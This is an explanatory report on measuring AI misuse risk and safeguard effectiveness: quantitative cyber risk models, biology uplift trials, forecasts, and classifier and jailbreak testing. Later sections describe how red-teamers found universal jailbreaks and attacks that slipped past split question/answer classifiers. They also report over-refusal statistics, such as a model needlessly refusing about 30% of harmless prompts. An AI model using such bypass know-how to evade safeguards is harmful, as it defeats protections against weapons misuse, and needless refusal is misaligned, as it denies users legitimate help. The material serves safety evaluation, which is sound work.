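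Once a model passes the easy tasks, the inference no longer applies. Passing does not prove that the model is dangerous, since a real attack may need laboratory skill, money or patience that no test question involves. Results can change quickly between models: METR reported a horizon of under three hours for Codex-Max, and seven months later its estimates for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270. If a developer had planned to rule out a risk for any model below 40 hours, the decision would have depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, but it could not have drawn that conclusion from the time horizon alone. When tests can no longer rule out a risk, a provider needs evidence of what people can accomplish with the model, for instance from trials that compare novices who use it with novices who do not.

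## Turning test results into estimates of harm

A hacking benchmark measures how well a model performs hacking tasks, but risk also depends on how many criminals would use the model, what they could already do without it, how well their targets defend themselves and how much damage a successful attack does. A provider has to combine the score with all of these factors to estimate harm, and most of them are hard to observe.

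### What the Code asks for

Three measures in the Code cover this work. Measure 2.2 lets the provider decide how many scenarios are appropriate for each systemic risk and how detailed they should be. Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which means working out how the events in a scenario lead to harm. Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm.

Samwald and colleagues accept a risk matrix as well as probability distributions and verbal ratings. The matrix is a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. A cell can contain words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges, such as a 1–10% chance a year and 10–100 million euros of harm. The ranges show how coarse a cell can be, because expected harm in this example is 100,000 euros a year at the low ends and 10 million at the high ends. Two risks in the same cell could therefore differ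 by a factor of 100.

The Model Report must contain the results of the risk modelling, the estimates and their justification, and the provider's assumptions about how people will use the model. The AI Office can therefore question the reasoning behind a rating of "moderate".

However, it has no agreed method to compare that reasoning with. The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for both modelling and estimation, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The established methods come from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify most of the ways a system might fail. That is much harder for a language model, which people can use for almost anything.

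### How a quantitative risk model works

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, made one of the first public attempts to estimate AI risk in monetary terms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives the general method.

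The work starts with nine scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a means of attack. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, steals its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The others range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks common in the past, and included only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

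The next step is to split the scenario into factors that someone can estimate separately:

R = N × A × P × D

R is the expected damage per year, N the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from each success. The researchers then divided P into the stages of the attack. For this they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one computer to another. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the probabilities multiply:

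P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability of completing a stage after completing the one before. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with an 80% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If an AI model raises the chance at each stage to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, so a modest improvement at every stage nearly doubles the success rate.

Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline for each factor, assuming that attackers get no significant help from AI. They used incident data, case studies and reports by police and security companies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. These baselines are the reference point for the later estimates, which include help from AI.

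To bring in test results, the researchers examined more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 practice hacking challenges, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark as markers of capability. An expert would then estimate how likely the attacker would be to complete a given stage with an AI that could solve tasks up to a given marker.

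*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, had linked one benchmark to one factor. For the small-company ransomware scenario, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of capability, or 50 estimates per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

The study used a modified version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, learn what the others think, and estimate again. For each question, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They met online between the two rounds to discuss their reasons.

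In the last step, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value for each factor, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, so that one person's optimism about attackers is not mixed with another's pessimism about damage. The results can support a claim such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds a billion dollars".

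### What SaferAI's cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI available in October 2025 than when they had no AI. Amateur phishing showed the largest relative increase. Estimated damage was significantly higher again for an imagined AI able to solve every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

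The count of seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help. The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are also weak evidence that AI reduces risk, because Murray and colleagues attributed them partly to how they obtained the estimates.

Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. These simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. Removing the long upper tail lowers the average, so expected damage could fall even when the simulated experts described AI as making little difference.

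Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times that of the simulated experts. The choice of estimator can therefore matter more than the difference between two generations of AI. The comparison does not show which group was more accurate, because the true increase is unknown.

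The human answers had problems too. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty. People who disagreed most with the group did not reliably report more uncertainty.

The phishing result also has weak construct validity, because phishing depends on deceiving people and neither benchmark tests that. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that they had no suitable benchmark for this skill and assumed that hacking scores gave some indication of it. Saturation also limits the estimates, because every AI that solves all the tasks receives the same one.

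For these reasons the researchers advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, and left out new defences. Their nine scenarios are too narrow to add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime.

### A worked example

The same four-factor product can be worked out by hand for a simple fraud. Suppose criminals use a model to write personal messages in which they pose as a relative who urgently needs money. All the figures below are invented.

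| Input | Low value | High value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.01% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Loss per success | €1,000 | €3,000 | 3 |
| Expected loss per year | €100,000 | €60 million | 600 |

The low estimate comes from 1 million attempts and 100 successes, and the high estimate from 10 million attempts and 20,000 successes. The high estimate is 600 times the low one, although none of the input ranges is unreasonably wide.

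Most of the gap comes from uncertainty about the success rate. If researchers could fix that rate at one value, the gap would shrink from 600 to 30, whereas fixing the number of attackers would only shrink it to 300. A provider with money for one study should therefore measure how often people fall for the messages rather than count attackers.

Multiplying all the low values, then all the high values, gives an extreme range. If the four inputs vary independently, they are unlikely to all be low or all be high at once. If each range is also a 90% interval and each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the total runs from about 0.4 million to 15 million euros, a factor of 38.

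But independence is doubtful for fraud. A trick that works more often is more profitable, so more criminals use it, and they use it more often. High values therefore tend to occur together, and the realistic range moves back towards the factor of 600.

Even the narrower range may be too wide to show whether the model increased harm. If the same fraud cost 2 million euros a year before the model existed, an estimate of 0.4 to 15 million is consistent with either a fall or a rise in losses. The provider would need better evidence on how much the model changes the success rate.

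### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers give one group access to a model and another group only the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine, and compare how well the groups do. The ratio of their success rates is a measure of uplift. The Code lists such studies among its examples of evaluation methods.

Uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, come closer to measuring risk than benchmarks do because they include the person using the model. A benchmark developer writes precise questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. If people without the model do the task just as well, the model adds little to the risk, even if it scores high on benchmarks.

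*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

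The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

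Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8% compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Too few people finished for the main comparison to show much. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. People with language models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

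### What the null result can show

The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, because nearly 95% of the participants who had access to the models failed to complete the core tasks. The trial is also evidence against relying on benchmarks alone, because the same models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

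The trial's result is not evidence that uplift was zero. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. An increase of that size could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

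The result is also not an upper limit on how much later models could help. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended. Their main difficulties included wrong DNA sequences and badly chosen reagents, which better models or specialised biology tools could reduce. Other difficulties may persist longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. People are also likely to get better at using models, though in this trial the participants who used them more did not do better at growing cells.

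The study's setting means its results could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The researchers supplied the materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and made the DNA assembly easier than it usually is. But an attacker might have years of training, a team, or far more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

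Timing is a general problem with trials like this. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. A provider assessing a new model before release can't wait that long, so it will often have a trial of an older model and benchmark scores for the new one. If the new model scores much higher than the old one, the provider has to judge how far the old result still applies. Even a recent and precise trial of laboratory skill would cover only part of the risk, because it wouldn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how far a disease would spread.

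### Forecasting a rare catastrophe

Researchers have mostly relied on expert forecasts to connect laboratory skill with deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if language models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

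Multiplying each probability by 100,000 deaths gives 300 expected deaths a year in the first case and 1,500 in the second. These are minimum figures, since an epidemic that meets the definition could kill many more.

When the researchers asked experts to assume both protections on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median estimate fell to about 0.4%, which removes nearly all of the increase. But screening is a duty for companies that sell DNA, so the figure does not show how much a model provider could achieve on its own. It is also a forecast of how well the measures would work, not a test result.

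The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check forecasts of this kind. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
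|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected language models to help much more than they did, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. The groups were small, so the ranking of virologists and superforecasters is uncertain. Still, the result gives reason to doubt any risk estimate that relies on specialists to judge what a benchmark score means in practice.

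After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked respondents for their forecast if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without. The median forecast in that scenario was 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only roughly doubled the original estimate of 0.3%.

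This response is smaller than in the earlier survey, where the assumed capabilities raised the median from 0.3% to 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and somewhat different questions, so the comparison is only rough. If the difference is real, experts may have read too much into test scores when they had no laboratory results to compare them with.

### The dispute over numbers

SaferAI's case for quantification rests largely on the history of nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of severe reactor accidents. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* quotes an adviser who had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the report, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk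 than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed from such events.

SaferAI concludes that a poor first estimate can still be useful if others can see how it was made. A critic can challenge one input, such as the number of attackers, and calculate how much the total changes. Analysts can also use numbers to compare scenarios, or a model with safeguards and one without, and regulators can use them to set acceptance thresholds. Numerical forecasts can also be shown to be wrong. The forecasters who predicted 27% for the laboratory trial learned how large their error was, whereas someone who had predicted "moderate uplift" could have argued that the result fitted.

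The nuclear precedent is imperfect because reactors, unlike attackers, don't try to defeat safety systems. In the comments on SaferAI's article, a critic named Fabien argued that attackers and defenders both respond to events. If AI makes an attack profitable, attempts may soar. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Multiplying four fixed factors leaves out these reactions, which he thought could change the estimate more than any error in the individual inputs.

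SaferAI conceded much of this. It said the biggest drawback of its risk models was probably that they are static, and agreed that treating the factors as independent was a limitation. Statistical techniques can link the factors, but someone has to estimate how strong each link is, and poor estimates could make the result worse.

Fabien's alternative was to ask experts directly for the total damage and let them take the reactions into account. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a survey about programs that spread by themselves, used direct questions. When told to assume that AI with the relevant capability was widely available, the median respondent roughly tripled their probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The sample was small, and the study describes all its estimates as highly uncertain.

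SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. Fabien answered that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how to combine the answers, because the organisers choose the formula. Neither side had compared the two methods on the same AI risk. SaferAI said it would like to use both and check one against the other, which seems the best way to settle the argument.

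Critics also object that numbers give a false impression of precision. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast of a large outbreak was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A newspaper or a minister is likely to remember only the 0.3%. Defenders can answer that a rating of "low" would hide the same disagreement, and that the remedy is to publish the range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, after participants had seen the trial results and each other's forecasts, but this doesn't show that the forecasts had become more accurate, because nobody knows the true probability.

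Some risks have hardly any record on which to base an estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, where experts can consult decades of incident data, with biological attacks, where they have to reason about events that have not happened. It recommends training participants to judge their own uncertainty, organising their disagreements carefully, and including people who know about biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity. These steps should reduce avoidable errors, but they cannot supply the missing base rate, so a biological estimate should have a wider range than a cyber estimate from an equally careful panel.

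Harmful manipulation raises a different difficulty, because people disagree about what to count. A campaign might change votes, reduce trust in elections or make people afraid to speak, and none of these has an obvious value in euros. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, instead describes levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for ten areas of harm that include democratic norms and civil rights. Experts can use such a scale without converting harms into money, but its levels, like the Code's verbal ratings, can't be added up.

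Even the financial part of that scale had a gap. It defined a severe loss as 100 million to 10 billion dollars and a catastrophic loss as at least 100 billion dollars, so a loss of 50 billion dollars fit neither category.

SaferAI proposes to quantify some risks but has chosen a more qualitative approach for loss of control. Jackson and colleagues describe a compromise in which assessors trace the paths from an AI system to harm, place each risk in a band, and write down their assumptions. Under the Code, a provider could estimate cyber risk in euros and rate manipulation as "moderate", but would still have to decide whether the overall risk from both was acceptable.

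## Measuring how much risk safeguards remove

A provider that has estimated the harm its model could do must then estimate how much of that harm its safeguards prevent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts predicted that DNA screening and protections on models would remove nearly all of the added risk of a large epidemic. Tests of safeguards give more direct evidence than predictions, but most measure something narrower than prevented harm, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks or the hours an expert needs to get past it.

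### Six kinds of safeguard

Providers can intervene at several points, from choosing the training data to closing a user's account. The last row of the table concerns a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the provider's other protections.

| Safeguard | What it does | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous material from the training data | Fall in score on tests of dangerous knowledge, in percentage points, and any fall on harmless subjects |
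| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Percentage of dangerous requests refused, and of harmless requests wrongly refused |
| Input and output classifiers | Screen questions and answers with separate software | Percentage of dangerous exchanges caught, percentage of ordinary traffic blocked, extra computing cost |
| Staged access | Reserves the strongest capabilities for vetted users | Difference in test scores between the public and restricted versions |
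| Account monitoring | Looks for patterns of misuse and restricts or bans users | Percentage of test accounts detected, and hours until detection |
| Security of model weights | Protects the model from theft | Number of ways in that testers find, and the kind of attacker the defences stop |

These measurements use different units, so they can't be added together. A provider that catches 95% of dangerous exchanges and takes two days to detect a suspicious account needs a model of how attackers behave to combine the two results.

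The evidence is also much better for some rows than for others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has seen early evidence that data filtering can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that it is still unclear how targeted and effective the technique can be in practice. Weight security has no common unit of measurement, and counting the weaknesses that testers found doesn't give the probability that the weights will be stolen.

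The effect of staged access can be measured fairly clearly when a provider offers the same model in two forms. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. Fable scores close to Mythos where its classifiers do not intervene, and close to an older model, Opus 4.8, where they do. The gap between Fable's and Mythos's scores shows how much capability an ordinary user loses, but not how much of it a determined attacker could recover.

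Safety scores for refusal training have to be reported with the rate at which the model avoids needlessly refusing harmless prompts, because a provider could raise the safety score to 100% by making the model refuse everything. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most dangerous biology prompts in a test set, slightly less than the 95.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.5, but it avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of the harmless prompts, up from 91.7%. The older GPT-5.4 had the best safety score of the three, 96.1%, but it needlessly refused about 30% of the harmless prompts.

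### Anthropic's tests of classifiers

Some of the most detailed public measurements concern Anthropic's classifiers, models trained to recognise exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting help that a model's safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for most dangerous requests in a field, so an attacker doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each question.

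*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% (about 19) of 5,000 sampled ordinary conversations. Further testing uncovered two types of attack that succeeded because one classifier checked only the question and another checked only the answer, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question.

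Screening in two stages then reduced the compute required. In the final system, a classifier called a probe, which uses very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to determine whether to block the exchange.

To compare the systems, Anthropic asked red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, to look for universal jailbreaks. Each had to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist points as an unprotected model's answer. A method that got harmful answers to more than five of the questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

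| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

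Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours testing the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no method produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the classifiers in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence for lower cost and few wrong refusals is strong because it comes from large amounts of ordinary use, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because it depends on very few events. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers partway through the series of tests, and the classifiers protected different models.

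The count also depends on who searches. No participant in the bounty programme found a method that got the two-stage system without a probe to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Expert hours and attackers' dollars

AISI measures protection by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In two tests of models released six months apart, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, a factor of about 40. The experts broke the first model with a publicly known technique but had to develop a new one for the second. Once found, both attacks worked about equally well. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so the improvement was in the effort required to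 find them.

The factor of 40 compares two systems in one of the best-defended fields, and it is not an industry average. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models aren't reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. It attributes the gains mostly to the money and effort developers put into their defences.

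Tests of cyber safeguards in 2026 showed fewer signs of progress. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. According to OpenAI, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see how it classified each request, so an ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer.

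FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the effort in money. It built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to find a combination that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts this cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across all the fields tested, and at less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. The developers of all four models have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so models can have very different protection even when their developers follow the same procedure.

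FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol, but AISI found one in every round. These results are compatible because FAR.AI simulated an attacker with little skill who relies on known techniques, while AISI's experts developed attacks with inside information. OpenAI had also worked to block the particular attacks AISI reported before the launch. The dollar figure is more useful to a provider whose risk scenario involves amateurs, and the expert hours are more useful to one worried about a well-funded group.

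Percentages vary just as much with the choice of questions. OpenAI reports that Sol's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases in its own test set. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. The two organisations may differ on which science they consider dangerous, and SecureBio tested the model during its limited release.

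### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester sends a filter 300 dangerous requests and the filter blocks them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a filter has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. A filter with a 1% failure rate would let through 10,000 of a million dangerous requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need 3 million trials without a failure.

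Even this modest guarantee holds only if each trial is a random draw from the requests the filter will face in use. That is a fair approximation for accidents, such as an ordinary user receiving a dangerous answer by chance. But an attacker uses each refusal to choose the next attempt, and repeats whatever works. A filter that fails on only 1 in 100,000 phrasings may fail almost every time against someone who has found a phrasing that gets through.

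Red-team attempts are also not independent. A tester who spends a week on small variations of one idea may send thousands of requests, but they provide little evidence about attacks based on other ideas. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system therefore contain less information than 198,000 random draws would.

A test in which a repaired safeguard blocks every attempt also doesn't show how often an untried attack would succeed. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's safeguards, then tried the best one on a hacking benchmark. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the original safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI improved them, it solved 0%. The last result is good evidence that the improvements stopped this attack,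 but AISI expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to its own.

Measuring the time until a system fails is closer to how attackers work. The 3/n rule also applies to hours. If red-teamers work for 1,500 hours without success, and successes arrive at a constant rate, that rate is at most about one per 500 hours. But the constant rate is another strong assumption, since a newly published technique can cut the time from weeks to minutes. A provider can make the result easier to interpret by stating how skilled the testers were, what they could see and when they stopped.

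### When layers fail together

Providers usually put several safeguards in front of a dangerous answer. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of dangerous requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. The share that gets through is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the filters fail independently, the second filter also misses 5% of what the first one missed, so 0.25% of requests get through, or 1 in 400. If the second filter misses everything the first one misses, it adds nothing and 5% get through. Most real pairs fall between these two cases. For example, if the second filter misses 40% of what the first one missed, 2% get through, eight times the figure for independent filters.

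OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.6 allow a rough check. Its monitoring system examines both the user's prompt and the model's response, and the system card gives the share of dangerous cases caught at each point and overall. The table is based on the assumption that the overall figure includes all cases caught at either point.

| Field | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the response | Missed by both, if independent | Missed overall |
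|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

On that reading, the system missed about four times as many cases in each field as it would have if the two checks' misses were independent. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the response check reduced the misses by less than one percentage point. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these are not the miss rates for ordinary traffic, but they show how misleading it would be to multiply the two checks' separate miss rates.

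Developers can make layers fail more independently. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model to refuse biological requests separately from its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no computing power to run. Attackers make failures less independent by searching for requests that defeat every layer at once. An attack that disguises the meaning of a text may get past several safeguards that rely on reading it.

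How the layers are combined also matters. In a two-stage system, the second classifier checks only what the first one flags, so a dangerous request gets through if either stage misses it. Two independent stages that each miss 5% would then let through 5% + (95% × 5%) = 9.75%, compared with 0.25% if both had to miss it. Developers reduce this problem by making the first stage very sensitive. Anthropic's probe flagged about 110 exchanges for every one that the system finally refused.

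The same arithmetic applies to the steps of an attack. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse requires dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak at each turn will soon fail. If each of 20 steps had an independent 50% chance of getting through, the whole attack would succeed about once in a million tries. But the chances are no longer independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same jailbreak works at every step. Some of the jailbreaks AISI found for Sol let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them.

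### Whether a blocked request is a prevented harm

OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This does not mean that they prevent ten times more harm, because the number of blocks rises not only when a filter gets better at recognising attacks, but also when more people attempt them or when the filter becomes stricter with everyone. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can create friction for harmless users.

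Most of the requests a filter blocks may not come from real attackers. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which ten come from people planning serious harm. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others. Each day it will block nine or ten dangerous requests and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks will be correct.

Conversely, a safeguard can reduce harm even when an attacker gets past it. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent because they require it to work with disguised or fragmented text. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But OpenAI's best attack on GPT-5.6 lowered the model's performance by less than one percentage point, so a provider can't assume that jailbroken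 answers are poor.

The larger uncertainty is what happens after a refusal. Some people will give up, while others will rephrase the request or try another model. If b is the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard blocks, and d is the share of those blocked attempts that succeed by another route, then in simplified form

reduction in harm = b × (1 − d)

If the filter blocks 95% of attackers (b), the reduction in risk is 95% if none of those blocked finds another route, 47.5% if half do, and 9.5% if nine in ten do. A test of the filter can measure b but not the share of blocked attackers who find another route (d), because the test ends when the filter refuses.

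### Displacement and the value of delay

If a chatbot refuses an attacker, the nearest alternative may be another company's chatbot. FAR.AI's prices suggest that someone who fails with Claude Fable 5 could switch to Grok 4.5 for less than the cost of a restaurant meal for two. The attacker could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found such models particularly hard to protect. Users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded.

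Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months. The lag seems to be longer for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the leading open model, GLM-5.3, 6–7 months behind. These estimates don't cover the lag for biological weapons, which could be different.

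Some of these alternatives may also fall outside the EU duties. Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are open-weight models that Chinese developers released between December 2025 and January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The duties may therefore do nothing to stop attackers who switch to these models.

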